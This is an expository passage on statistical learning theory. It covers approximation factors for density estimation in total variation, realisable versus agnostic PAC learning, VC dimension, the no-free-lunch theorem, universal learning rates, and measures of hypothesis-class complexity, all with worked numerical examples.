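The excess risks above are all differences, a definition that works less well when the learner has to return a probability distribution instead of a prediction rule. Let p be the unknown distribution of some unlabelled observations, and let q₁, …, qₙ be candidate distributions. The learner returns a distribution q that should be close to p in *total variation distance*, TV(p, q), the largest difference between an event's probabilities under p and q. The concept class contains every distribution, and the candidates form the touchstone class. Let OPT be the distance from p to the nearest candidate. By analogy with excess risk, one would hope to guarantee that TV(p, q) ≤ OPT + ε.

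No loss on single observations has total variation distance as its expected value, so the learner has no empirical risk to minimise. If such a loss existed, the distance from a distribution q to an even mixture of two data generators would be the average of the distances from q to each. Let q be a fair coin. Its distance is one half from a coin that always lands heads and one half from a coin that always lands tails, so the average is one half. But an even mixture of those two generators is a fair coin, whose distance from q is 0.

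The learner also cannot reliably estimate the distance from a moderate sample. Suppose p is uniform either over a million points or over an unknown half of them. A sample of 100 rarely contains repeated points in either case, and without repeats the two cases look alike. But the distance from p to the uniform distribution on all million points is 0 in the first case and one half in the second. Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019), in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation*, note that estimating the distance takes a sample at least proportional to the number of points, which is impossible on an infinite domain.

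An example with two candidates shows the drawback. A huge finite domain has equal halves A and B. Candidate q₁ spreads 51 per cent of its probability evenly over A and 49 per cent evenly over B, while q₂ has these percentages the other way round. The distribution p is q₁ with all the probability on about 2 per cent of the points in A, chosen at random, moved to equally many random points in B. This shifts one percentage point, so p gives A and B half the probability each and TV(p, q₁) = 0.01, while TV(p, q₂) is about 0.029.

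A second possible generator, p′, is built from q₂ by the same steps, with A and B exchanged. It is 0.01 from q₂ and about 0.029 from q₁. Under both generators, half of the observations fall in each half of the domain, and they look evenly spread unless points repeat. A proper learner must therefore guess between q₁ and q₂, and a wrong guess is about 2.9 times as far from the true generator as the best candidate is. An improper learner can return the uniform distribution, which is about 0.0196 from both p and p′. No output has a lower average distance from the two generators, so even the best improper learner is nearly twice as far from the true generator as the best candidate is. With a smaller shift of probability, the two ratios approach 3 and 2.

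The attainable guarantees have the form

TV(p, q) ≤ α · OPT + ε,

where larger samples reduce ε but not α. *Nearly-Linear Time Private Hypothesis Selection with the Optimal Approximation Factor* (2025) calls such a learner semi-agnostic. The table gives the lowest value of α that works for every list of n candidates and every p.

| What the learner may return | Sample size | Best α |
|---|---|---|
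| One of the n candidates | Independent of the domain | 3 |
| A mixture of the n candidates | Independent of the domain | 3 − 2/n |
| Any distribution | Independent of the domain | 2 |
| One of the n candidates | Proportional to the size of a finite domain | 1 |

The last row has α = 1, so it recovers the additive definition. It requires enough observations to estimate the probability of every event, on the order of the domain size divided by ε².

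The factor 3 comes from a method that Yatracos published in 1985. For two candidates, let E be the set of points to which q₁ gives more probability than q₂. The learner estimates p(E) from the sample and returns the candidate whose probability for E is closer to the estimate. Suppose the estimate is exact and q₁ is nearer to p, but the learner picks q₂. Then q₁(E) is within OPT of p(E), and q₂(E) is at least as close, so the two candidates differ by at most 2 × OPT on E. They differ most on E, so TV(q₁, q₂) ≤ 2 × OPT. Since q₁ is within OPT of p, the triangle inequality gives TV(p, q₂) ≤ 3 × OPT. For n candidates, the learner needs the probabilities of fewer than n² such sets, so the sample only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

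Bousquet and colleagues obtained the factor 2 by looking for a distribution q that is no further from any candidate than p is, up to ε. At least one such distribution exists, namely p itself. If q\* is the candidate nearest to p, then

TV(p, q) ≤ TV(p, q\*) + TV(q\*, q) ≤ 2 × OPT + ε.

They also argued that proper learners cannot improve on 3. In *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?*, Aamand, Aliakbarpour and colleagues (2025) found and repaired an error in that proof and determined the factor for mixtures. In their hardest case with n candidates, every candidate except the best is three times as far from p as the best, and the learner cannot tell which is which. It can do no better than mix them equally, which gives a factor of (3(n − 1) + 1)/n = 3 − 2/n, or 2 for two candidates and 2.8 for ten.

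A learner must therefore return something other than a mixture to achieve the factor 2 for long lists. Earlier methods that did this took time that grew with the size of the domain, so they could not run on an infinite one. Kale, Shaeiri and Talwar (2026) removed this dependence for countable domains in *Statistically Optimal and Near Linear Time Hypothesis Selection*. Their learner keeps a weight for each candidate and increases it when the learner's current answer is too far from that candidate. The next answer at each point is a weighted quantile of the probabilities that the candidates assign there. The final answer is an average of these answers, rescaled to total probability 1, and need not be a mixture of the candidates. The learner needs the same number of observations from p as Yatracos's method, up to a constant.

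The multiplier's effect depends on OPT. If some candidate is exactly right, OPT is 0 and the multiplier has no effect. If the nearest candidate is at distance 0.01, a factor of 3 allows a distance of 0.03. Total variation distance is never more than 1, so a guarantee with factor 3 excludes nothing once OPT reaches one third, and a guarantee with factor 2 excludes nothing once OPT reaches one half.

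The multiplier also undermines a standard way of making a learner more reliable. When the criterion is an expected loss, one can run a learner several times and keep the result with the lowest loss on fresh data. Here, Aamand and colleagues point out, choosing the best of several distributions is the original problem again. Repeating a factor-3 method and then using it to choose among the results guarantees only a factor of 9. Their factor-3 method took time inversely proportional to the permitted probability of failure. *Hypothesis Selection via Weighted Medians* (Zou, 2026) gives a factor-3 method whose time grows only with the logarithm of that inverse, so reducing the failure probability from one in a hundred to one in a million adds relatively little running time.

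## What a learning guarantee promises, and over which data generators

Excess risk describes one learned rule under one data generator. A learning guarantee bounds it before anyone draws a sample, for every generator considered possible. The guarantee's strength depends on which generators are included and on the order in which the definition introduces the learner, the sample size and the generator.

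### Realisable and agnostic PAC learnability

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines learnability by sample size alone and treats computing time separately. In both of its main definitions, H is a class of rules that assign the label 0 or 1, and the loss is zero–one.

| | PAC learnable (realisable) | Agnostically PAC learnable |
|---|---|---|
| There exist | a learner A and a function m(ε, δ) | a learner A and a function m(ε, δ) |
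| such that for all | ε and δ between 0 and 1 | ε and δ between 0 and 1 |
| and for every | P under which some rule in H has risk 0 | P on X × {0, 1} |
| and every | n ≥ m(ε, δ), | n ≥ m(ε, δ), |
| with probability at least 1 − δ over samples S of size n from P, | R_P(A(S)) ≤ ε | R_P(A(S)) ≤ inf R_P(H) + ε |

The learner and the function m are chosen before P, so the same learner and sample size must work for every generator that the definition allows. Blumer and colleagues likewise required that the sample size not depend on the distribution of instances. The probability 1 − δ is over samples from a fixed P. With δ = 0.05, the learner may fail on at most one sample in twenty from each generator, so failing more often than that on even one generator violates the guarantee.

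In general, neither ε nor δ can be zero. If 70 per cent of mangoes are good, a shopper who tastes five will find all five bad about once in 400 tries, and δ allows for such samples. The accuracy ε allows for details of P that even a typical finite sample misses.

In the realisable definition, H determines which data generators the guarantee covers. In the agnostic definition, the guarantee covers every joint distribution, and H is only the touchstone class. An agnostic learner for H is also a realisable learner for H, because inf R_P(H) is 0 whenever some rule in H has risk 0. However, the agnostic guarantee can still allow high risk. Under G2, a learner that competes with thresholds at ε = 0.05 may return a rule with risk 0.39.

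### Proofs for a finite class

Suppose H is finite and some rule in it has risk 0. ERM then returns a rule with empirical risk 0, and it fails only if that rule is bad, meaning that its risk exceeds ε. A bad rule gets a single observation right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all n observations with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. The chance that any bad rule fits the sample is therefore at most |H|e^(−εn). This is no more than δ when

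n ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε.

For 1,000 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 198.1, so 199 observations are enough.

In the agnostic case a good rule may make mistakes too, so a single error no longer rules anything out. The proof instead uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its mean. For a fixed rule h and any t > 0,

Pr(|R_S(h) − R_P(h)| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

By the union bound, the probability that any rule in H has a gap above t is at most 2|H|e^(−2nt²). Take t = ε/2. As shown earlier, if every empirical risk is within ε/2 of the risk, ERM returns a rule within ε of the best in H. The failure probability is at most δ when

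n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε².

With the same 1,000 rules and tolerances, this gives 8,478 observations, over forty times as many. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 3*, also states the bound as a limit on excess risk, which is at most √(2 ln(2|H|/δ)/n) with n observations. At n = 199, this limit is 0.33, compared with 0.05 in the realisable case.

The size of the class matters much less than ε because it enters through a logarithm. Increasing the class from a thousand rules to a million raises the two figures only to 337 and 14,004.

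### Where the square comes from

The two proofs reject bad rules in different ways. In the realisable case, one mistake is enough to eliminate a rule. A rule with risk 0.05 survives 59 observations with probability just under 0.05. A rule with half that risk needs 119 observations for its survival probability to fall below 0.05. The number of observations needed grows like 1/ε.

Now suppose two rules disagree on every instance and have risks 0.475 and 0.525. The learner has to find out which rule has the lower risk. The standard deviation of each empirical risk is about 0.5/√n, so the sample has to be large enough to make this small compared with the difference of 0.05. It takes about 1,080 observations to reduce the chance that the worse rule has the lower empirical risk to one in twenty. Halving the difference raises this to about 4,300, so the number grows like 1/ε².

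Label noise alone does not make the required sample size grow with the inverse square of the error tolerance. Under G1, the thresholds at 0.4 and 0.45 differ in risk by 0.04. They disagree only on the 5 per cent of instances between 0.4 and 0.45, where the threshold at 0.4 is right nine times in ten. A sample of 200 has about ten observations in that range, and the chance that noise reverses at least half of ten labels is about 0.002. Comparing two rules takes the most data when they disagree often and each is right on about half of the instances where they disagree. The agnostic setting allows generators that produce such comparisons, whereas the noisy realisable setting excludes them if the noise rate is well below one half.

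### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Neither formula gives a finite sample size when H is infinite. One way round this is to count only the thresholds a computer can represent, of which there are at most 2⁶⁴ if each is stored as a 64-bit number. At ε = δ = 0.05, the realisable formula then requires 948 observations. A drawback, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out, is that this figure depends on how the machine represents numbers.

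A direct argument for thresholds gives a better bound. It uses two stretches, each of probability ε, one on each side of the true threshold. If the sample has an instance in each stretch, any threshold that fits the sample lies between those instances and has risk at most ε. A sample of n observations misses a given stretch with probability at most e^(−εn), so ln(2/δ)/ε observations are enough, however many thresholds the class contains. At the same tolerances, this is 74 observations.

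The general result is the *fundamental theorem of statistical learning*. For labels 0 and 1, zero–one loss and classes that meet the measurability condition described earlier, these statements are equivalent:

- H has finite VC dimension.
- H is PAC learnable.
- H is agnostically PAC learnable.
- Uniform convergence holds for H, with a sample size that depends only on ε and δ.
- Every ERM learner over H succeeds, in both the realisable and the agnostic setting.

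The proof that a finite VC dimension is enough follows the finite-class argument but counts labellings instead of rules. It replaces the true risk with the empirical risk on an imaginary second sample of the same size from the same P, so only the labels that rules assign to the 2n instances matter. Exchanging the i-th observations of the two samples does not change their joint distribution. For a fixed labelling, the difference between the two empirical risks is therefore an average of n terms with random signs, and a large difference is unlikely by Hoeffding's inequality. The proof then applies the union bound over the possible labellings.

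A lemma that Sauer, Shelah and Perles found independently limits their number. A class with VC dimension d produces at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

labellings of n points, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. Once n exceeds d + 1, this is at most (en/d)^d, a polynomial in n. Intervals, with d = 2, produce 37 of the 256 labellings of eight points. On 20,000 points they produce about 200 million, out of 2 to the power 20,000.

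If τ(2n) is the largest number of labellings that H produces on 2n points, the largest gap in H between risk and empirical risk is, on average over samples, at most

(4 + √ln τ(2n))/√(2n).

For intervals and 10,000 observations this is about 0.06. It tends to 0 as n grows because ln τ(2n) grows only like d ln n. For a class of infinite VC dimension, τ(2n) is 2^(2n), and the bound never falls below a positive constant.

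Up to constant factors, the required sample sizes are as follows.

| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound for ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Realisable | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε |
| Agnostic | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |

The constants can be large. For thresholds at ε = δ = 0.05, an explicit bound from Blumer and colleagues gives 1,284 observations, while the direct argument gives 74. Hanneke and Xu note that for some classes no proper learner can avoid the ln(1/ε) factor in the realisable row, though several improper learners do. In the agnostic setting, ERM matches the lower bound in the worst case over inf R_P(H), but it can be suboptimal when inf R_P(H) is treated as known.

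### Agnostic learning without uniform convergence

Uniform convergence explains why the realisable and agnostic definitions pick out the same classes, but it is not the only explanation. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, turn any realisable learner into an agnostic one in three steps:

1. Draw some instances without labels, and a separate labelled sample.
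2. Run the realisable learner once for each way that H can label the unlabelled instances, and collect the rules it returns.
3. Return the collected rule with the lowest empirical risk on the labelled sample.

One of the labellings in step 2 is the one given by the best rule in H. On that labelling, the realisable learner very probably returns a rule close to the best one, even though it does not identify which labelling that is. Step 3 is then ERM over a finite class.

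Thresholds can label 74 unlabelled instances in at most 75 ways, so there are at most 75 candidate rules. At ε = δ = 0.05, the finite-class formula requires 6,406 labelled observations to choose among them. The tolerances and failure probabilities of the two stages add up, so the final rule's error is within 0.10 of the best threshold's with probability at least 0.90.

This argument still works where uniform convergence fails. Suppose the learner knows that instances are uniformly distributed on the unit interval, and H contains all rules that label finitely many instances 1 and the rest 0. Every rule in H then outputs 0 with probability 1, so the learner can return "always 0" without seeing any data. But if all the true labels are 0, then for every sample, the rule in H that labels exactly the sampled instances 1 has empirical risk 1 and risk 0. Realisable and agnostic learning are not equivalent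 for some problems with infinitely many labels. In these problems, each label can encode the whole rule in its later digits, which makes learning trivial without noise, but even the slightest noise destroys those digits.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Infinite VC dimension prevents learning because of a theorem about learners in general. In the form given by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, let A be any learner for labels 0 and 1, and let the sample size n be less than half the number of instances in X. Then there is a data generator P with two properties:

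- some rule f has risk 0 under P;
- with probability at least 1/7 over samples of size n, A returns a rule with risk at least 1/8.

The proof takes any 2n instances and lets P be uniform over them, with labels given by a function f. It shows that A does badly on average over the 2^(2n) candidates for f, so A must do badly on at least one.

With the n sampled instances fixed, let v be any of the 2n instances outside the sample. Each candidate has a partner that differs from it only at v. Both candidates produce the same sample, so A returns the same rule for both, and that rule is wrong at v for exactly one of them. A therefore errs at v for half of the candidates. At least n of the 2n instances are missing from the sample, so the average risk over all candidates is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

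This holds whichever instances the sample contains, so it also holds on average over samples. A's expected risk is therefore at least 1/4 under at least one candidate f. Let p be the probability that A's risk under this f is at least 1/8. Since risk never exceeds 1, the expected risk is at most p + (1 − p)/8. This can reach 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7, which completes the proof.

Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, checked the argument in the proof assistant Isabelle. The formal version explicitly assumes that the sample contains at least one observation, that single instances are measurable, and that the learner is a measurable function of the sample and the new instance. It places no other limit on how the learner works.

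The fractions 1/8 and 1/7 come from using only twice as many instances as observations. With at least k times as many, the expected risk can be as high as 1/2 − 1/(2k), or 0.45 for k = 10. If X is infinite, the expected risk can come arbitrarily close to 1/2, the risk of guessing.

The difficult generator depends on the learner. A learner that always returns f has risk 0 under it. ERM over any 1,000 rules that include f needs only 71 observations to have risk at most 1/8 with probability at least 6/7. The theorem therefore rules out a single learner that succeeds on every noiseless generator at a fixed sample size, but every such generator is easy for some learner. (Whether this leaves room for a general preference for simple rules is a separate question.)

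The theorem is also consistent with the agnostic learnability of small classes. Under the difficult generator, ERM over thresholds still comes close to the best threshold, but that threshold may be poor, in which case the risk comes from approximation error. Krishnamurthy explains that a large class moves the difficulty into the estimation error and a small one moves it into the approximation error, but no class removes it for every P.

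If H shatters 2n instances, every candidate f in the proof agrees with some rule in H on those instances, so a realisable learner for H has to handle the difficult generator. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so no sample size is enough for it. The theorem also applies to classes of finite VC dimension. Linear separators on 1,000 coordinates shatter 1,000 points, so for every learner there is a linear separator and a distribution of instances on which 500 observations are not enough.

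Spreading the probability unevenly over a shattered set of d instances gives the rate d/ε. If one instance has probability 1 − 8ε and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε, about 8εn of the n observations fall on those others. Until about d/2 observations have fallen there, the learner has seen at most half of those instances, and a risk of 1/8 within that group is a risk of ε overall. The rate d/ε² comes from noisy labels. If each shattered instance has the label 1 with a probability slightly above or below one half, by an amount of order ε, the learner faces d separate comparisons like the one between the risks 0.475 and 0.525.

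### Fixed labels that no rule in the class produces

In the agnostic PAC model of 1994, every instance has one fixed label, but the labels need not follow any rule in H. This model lies between the realisable setting, where the rate is about d/ε, and the current agnostic setting, where it is d/ε². The noisy construction raises the question of whether the ε² is still needed when each instance's label is fixed.

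The required sample size depends on the *diameter* K of the class, the largest number of instances on which two of its rules disagree. The class of thresholds on the unit interval has infinite diameter, while the class of rules that label at most one instance 1 has diameter 2. In 2014 Ben-David and Urner showed that every class of infinite diameter still needs a sample of order 1/ε², and that a sample of about K/ε is enough when the diameter is finite.

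Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, reduced the dependence on K to a cube root. For a fixed failure probability and small ε, they proved an upper bound of

K^(1/3) · d^(2/3)/ε,

up to logarithmic factors. They also constructed classes of every VC dimension for which no learner can do better, apart from those factors.

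Labels can be fixed for each instance and still split almost evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose someone tosses a slightly biased coin once for each of a million instances and records each result as that instance's permanent label. A sample of a thousand almost never repeats an instance, so its labels look like noise. If H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", finding the better rule is as hard as working out which way the coin is biased.

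With fewer instances, a learner can exploit the fact that labels never change. The learner of Ben-David and colleagues first finds the empirical risk minimiser, then replaces its prediction with the recorded label at every instance in the sample. The resulting predictor is usually outside H. Only the labels of instances outside the sample remain uncertain.

A rough calculation with two rules shows why a cube root appears. Let the rules disagree on K equally probable instances with total probability q, and let a fraction 1/2 + β of the labels there favour the better rule. Choosing the worse rule adds 2βq to the error, which matters only if β is at least of order ε/q. Of n observations, about nq fall in this region, and the learner can detect the bias once nq is about 1/β². The learner can instead memorise the labels it sees, which covers a fraction nq/K of the region and makes up for a wrong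 choice once that fraction is about β. When β is about ε/q, detecting the bias takes about q/ε² observations and memorising takes about Kε/q². The hardest q makes these equal, which gives q = K^(1/3)ε and a sample size of K^(1/3)/ε.

The gain appears only at high accuracy. For two rules with K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the explicit bound is about 5,700 observations at ε = 0.05, more than the 3,506 from the ordinary agnostic formula. At ε = 0.001, the explicit bound is about 284,000, compared with 8.8 million from the ordinary formula.

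When the diameter is infinite, the exact factor that multiplies 1/ε² is still unknown. Ben-David and colleagues bound it from above by the smallest VC dimension obtainable by changing each rule in H on a bounded number of instances. The known lower bound is the largest number of groups of instances, each arbitrarily large, that H can label in every combination when all instances in a group share a label. For intervals both numbers are 2, and nobody knows whether they differ for any class.

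### Letting the sample size depend on the generator

All the guarantees so far fix the sample size before the generator is chosen. Weaker definitions let the sample size depend on more factors. In *nonuniform* learning, it may depend on the rule h in H that the learner competes with, but still not on P. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that this is possible exactly when H is a countable union of agnostically PAC learnable classes. The class of all finite unions of intervals is an example. Unions of at most s intervals have VC dimension 2s, so the whole class has infinite VC dimension and is not PAC learnable. A learner can still compete with any particular union, but it needs a larger sample for unions with more intervals.

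*Universal* learning goes further and lets the constants depend on P itself. Hanneke and Moran call H agnostically learnable at rate R if there is a learner such that, for every P, there are constants C and c greater than 0 for which

E[R_P(A(S))] − inf R_P(H) ≤ C · R(cn) for all n.

The learner is still fixed before P, but the constants may now depend on P. In 2021 Bousquet, Hanneke and three colleagues worked out the possible rates in the realisable setting. Hanneke and Moran later extended the theory to every P and found four possible rates for classes of at least two rules.

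| Structure of H | Best agnostic rate | Best realisable rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | Any 1,000 rules |
| Infinite, with no infinite Littlestone tree | e^(−o(n)) | e^(−n) | Thresholds on the natural numbers |
| Infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree | o(n^(−1/2)) | 1/n | Thresholds on the real line |
| Infinite VCL tree | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | All rules on an infinite set |

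(In the realisable column, a pair of opposite rules is an exception, because one observation settles which is right.)

A *Littlestone tree* has an instance at each node and two branches from it, labelled 0 and 1. For every finite path, H must contain a rule that gives the labels along it. For thresholds on the real line, the tree can start at 0.5, move to 0.25 after the label 1 and to 0.75 after the label 0, and keep halving the remaining interval. This tree never ends, because some threshold always lies in that interval. For thresholds on the natural numbers, the label 1 at k leaves only finitely many thresholds, so every Littlestone tree has a path that ends. A *VCL tree* has one instance at the root, two at each node on the next level, then three, and so on, with a branch for every labelling of the instances at a node. A class of finite VC dimension cannot have an infinite VCL tree, because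 the nodes eventually hold more instances than the class can shatter.

The rate e^(−o(n)) means the learner can achieve any rate e^(−ψ(n)) for which ψ(n)/n tends to 0, but not an exponential rate for every P. The rate o(n^(−1/2)) means √n times the excess tends to 0 for every P, but no single function that falls faster than n^(−1/2) bounds the excess for every P, even with constants that depend on P.

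A class can be universally learnable at a fast rate without being uniformly learnable. One example is the class of rules that label pairs of natural numbers 0 or 1 and never switch from 1 to 0 when either number increases. In any list such as (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 0), no pair is at least as large as another in both coordinates, so the class can label the list in every possible way. Such lists can have any length, so the VC dimension is infinite and the class is not PAC learnable. However, the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, so a suitable learner achieves a near-exponential rate for every P.

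That learner cannot be an arbitrary ERM. Hanneke and Xu found that the rate guaranteed for every ERM in the agnostic setting is e^(−n) for finite classes, o(n^(−1/2)) for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and at best arbitrarily slow for classes of infinite VC dimension. This is partly because the guarantee must hold even when an ERM breaks ties in the worst possible way.

Hanneke and Moran's learners may return rules outside H. This makes a generator such as G2 easy when H is the class of thresholds, because a learner that approaches the Bayes risk eventually has lower risk than every rule in H. The hard cases are those where H contains rules whose risk equals the Bayes risk or comes arbitrarily close to it.

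### What constants that depend on P leave out

The finite case shows what a universal rate is worth. Let g be the gap in risk between the best rules in H and the next best under P. ERM can return a worse rule only if some empirical risk is off by at least g/2, so by Hoeffding's inequality its expected excess is at most

2|H|e^(−g²n/2).

This bound decreases exponentially in n, but its rate depends on g, which is a property of P that the learner does not know. With 1,000 rules and g = 0.05, the bound falls to 0.05 at 8,478 observations, the same number as in the agnostic PAC guarantee. With g = 0.001, reaching 0.05 takes about 21 million observations. For any sample size, some generators have a g so small that the bound exceeds 1 and therefore guarantees nothing.

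This is also why a finite class can have both a uniform rate of n^(−1/2) and a universal rate of e^(−n). For each n, the worst generator has a gap of about 1/√n and an excess of about the same size. For any one generator, the gap stays fixed as n grows, so the excess eventually falls exponentially. The universal rate describes the eventual shape of one learning curve. It supports choosing one learner over another for large samples, but we can't use it to decide how many mangoes to taste.

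### Learners that reach the Bayes risk for every P

A learner is *universally Bayes-consistent* if its expected risk tends to the Bayes risk for every P as the sample grows. Such learners exist on a very wide range of instance spaces, including the unit interval and the plane, and Hanneke and Moran use one as a component of their own learner. Their existence can seem to contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem's difficult generators all have Bayes risk 0, so a consistent learner's expected risk must tend to 0 on every one of them.

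Both results are true because the difficult generator changes with n. For example, a learner on the natural numbers might memorise the labels in its sample and predict 0 elsewhere. Each generator draws uniformly from a finite set of numbers with fixed labels, half of them 1. The table shows the learner's expected risk.

| Numbers in the set | n = 100 | n = 2,000 | n = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.00002 | Practically 0 |
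| 4,000 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.00002 |
| 80,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

The risk goes to 0 along each row, as consistency requires, and approaches one half down each column, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorem. With a larger sample, it takes a larger set to bring the risk near one half. MLweb's *No free lunch theorems* states the general result that, at every sample size, every learner, even a consistent one, has an expected risk arbitrarily close to one half under some generator with Bayes risk 0.

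In the examples above, each generator becomes easy once the sample is large enough for it. The last row of the table of universal rates gives a stronger result. If H contains every rule on an infinite set, then for any learner and any function R(n) that tends to 0, however slowly, there is one fixed P under which the excess risk is at least of order R(n) at infinitely many sample sizes. For the memorising learner, one slow case is a noiseless generator that labels every number 1 and draws each number i, from 2 upwards, with probability proportional to 1/(i ln² i). The learner's risk is the total probability of the numbers it has not seen, which falls roughly like 1/ln n. This tends to 0, but halving it requires squaring the sample size, from a thousand observations to a million and then to a million million.

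## Measuring the complexity of a hypothesis class on its own

The sample sizes in PAC guarantees depend on H through one number, such as its VC dimension, which does not depend on the concept class. Such numbers measure the *capacity* of a class, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. People also judge complexity by the number of parameters, a limit on the size of the weights, or the length of descriptions. None of these measures depends on the pattern behind the labels, but each depends on something besides the functions in H.

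| Measure | What it records | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | How many numbers pick out a rule | The choice of parameters |
| VC dimension | The largest set of instances that H shatters | The instance space X |
| Rademacher complexity | How well H fits coin-toss labels | The distribution of instances and the sample size |
| Norm | How large a rule's weights may be | The parameters and the units of measurement |
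| Description length | How many bits it takes to write a rule down | The encoding |

### One parameter and infinite VC dimension

Counting parameters measures complexity well for linear separators. On k coordinates, a linear separator has k weights and a constant, for a total of k + 1 parameters, and the class has VC dimension k + 1. Counting parameters doesn't measure complexity well for the *sine family*, whose rules label x as 1 when sin(αx) is at least 0 and as 0 otherwise. Each rule has a single parameter, α, but the class has infinite VC dimension.

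To give the instances 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 the labels 1, 0 and 1, we can set α = 101π. The values of αx are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π. Because the sine repeats every 2π, sin(αx) is positive for the first and third instances and negative for the second. For the instances 0.1, 0.01 and so on down to 10⁻ⁿ, we find α by starting with 1, adding 10ⁱ for each instance 10⁻ⁱ that should have the label 0, and multiplying the total by π. Each digit of α/π before the final 1 controls one label, and α/π can have as many digits as we like.

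The single parameter can therefore hold an unlimited amount of information. If a computer stores α in 64 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁴ rules, and the VC dimension is at most 64. Limiting the size of α also makes the VC dimension finite. If instances lie between 0 and 1 and α lies between 0 and A, each rule's label changes at most A/π times, so the VC dimension is at most A/π.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos used the sine family to argue that VC dimension does not measure simplicity, since a class with one parameter looks very simple. In the 2025 paper *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg replies that a class able to fit any labels is complex in an equally natural sense. Unlike VC dimension, the parameter count also depends on how the functions are written down.

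VC dimension depends on what counts as an instance, as the mangoes on the diagonal showed, and on what counts as one observation. Sterkenburg's 2026 paper mentions the case of merging every two observations into one. This lowers the VC dimension, but it also reduces the number of observations, so it does not make learning easier.

### Rademacher complexity

VC dimension takes no account of how probable the instances are. To define a measure that does, write the two labels as −1 and +1, draw n instances from P, and toss a fair coin for each one to get a sign σᵢ, also −1 or +1. The *Rademacher complexity* of H is

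Rad_n(H) = E[ sup over h in H of (1/n) × (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) ],

where the expectation is over the instances and the coin tosses. For any one set of tosses, the supremum equals 1 minus twice the lowest empirical risk in H when the coin-toss signs serve as labels. The measure therefore records how well ERM could fit pure noise. It is 1 if H shatters every sample and 0 if H contains only one rule.

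For thresholds on a line where no instance occurs twice, the Rademacher complexity is 0.46 for 8 observations, 0.15 for 100 and 0.016 for 10,000. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

R_P(h) ≤ R_S(h) + Rad_n(H) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

At δ = 0.05 and 10,000 observations, the last two terms add up to 0.028 for thresholds.

The distribution of instances can greatly change a class's Rademacher complexity. For example, the class of all rules that label finitely many instances 1 has infinite VC dimension under both of the following distributions. If instances are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the class shatters almost every sample, and its Rademacher complexity is 1 at every sample size. If P always produces the same instance, the complexity at 100 observations is only 0.08.

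Rademacher complexity depends on the data generator's distribution of instances but not on its label probabilities. A learner that can carry out ERM can estimate it from unlabelled instances by labelling them with coin tosses and running ERM on the result.

### Norm and description length

A linear rule scores each instance by multiplying its coordinates by weights and adding the results. Suppose the usual *norm* of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, is at most B, and every instance lies within distance R of the origin. Then the Rademacher complexity of the scores is at most BR/√n, however many coordinates there are.

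A limit on the norm restricts the predicted labels only when combined with another condition. Halving all the weights of a linear separator halves its scores but does not change their signs, so its predictions stay the same. But if every score must be at least 1 or at most −1, a limit of B on the norm keeps all instances at least 1/B from the boundary. This is the margin assumption again, with γ = 1/B. The norm also depends on the units. If the shopper records softness from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the same rule needs a softness weight one hundredth as large.

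*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write a rule down in some fixed encoding. There are fewer than 2^(b+1) strings of at most b bits, so the class of rules they describe is finite and has VC dimension at most b. If the encoding is a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest program that produces an object is its *Kolmogorov complexity*. No program can compute this number for every object. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, note that changing the language changes the number by at most a constant. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but for short ones it can be larger than the difference of interest.

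### Simple classes of complicated rules

VC dimension and Rademacher complexity apply to a class, while description length applies primarily to a single rule. A class can be simple even when all its members are complicated. Suppose there are a million possible instances, and each of ten rules is created by tossing a coin for every instance. In any ordinary encoding each rule takes about a million bits, but ten rules can shatter at most three instances. At ε = δ = 0.05, the agnostic formula for finite classes gives 4,794 observations, the same number it gives for ten rules that each fit on one line.

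Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, give a more practical example. Suppose an engineer has 100 million trained models to choose from and picks the one with the lowest error on 20,000 fresh examples. With probability above 99 per cent, that error is within 3.4 percentage points of the model's risk. The only property of the models used in the calculation is their number, so the result holds even if they are enormous neural networks.

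The opposite combination is impossible for description length, because there are few short descriptions and so a class of rules with short descriptions has to be small. In a well-known 1987 argument, Blumer and colleagues used this fact to conclude that *Occam's razor*, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, leads to accurate prediction. But their proof relies only on the class being small. As Sterkenburg recounts, Judea Pearl had already remarked in 1978 that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", because any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same results. In 2020 Daniel Herrmann made the point with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which searches small classes of complicated rules and has a parallel guarantee.

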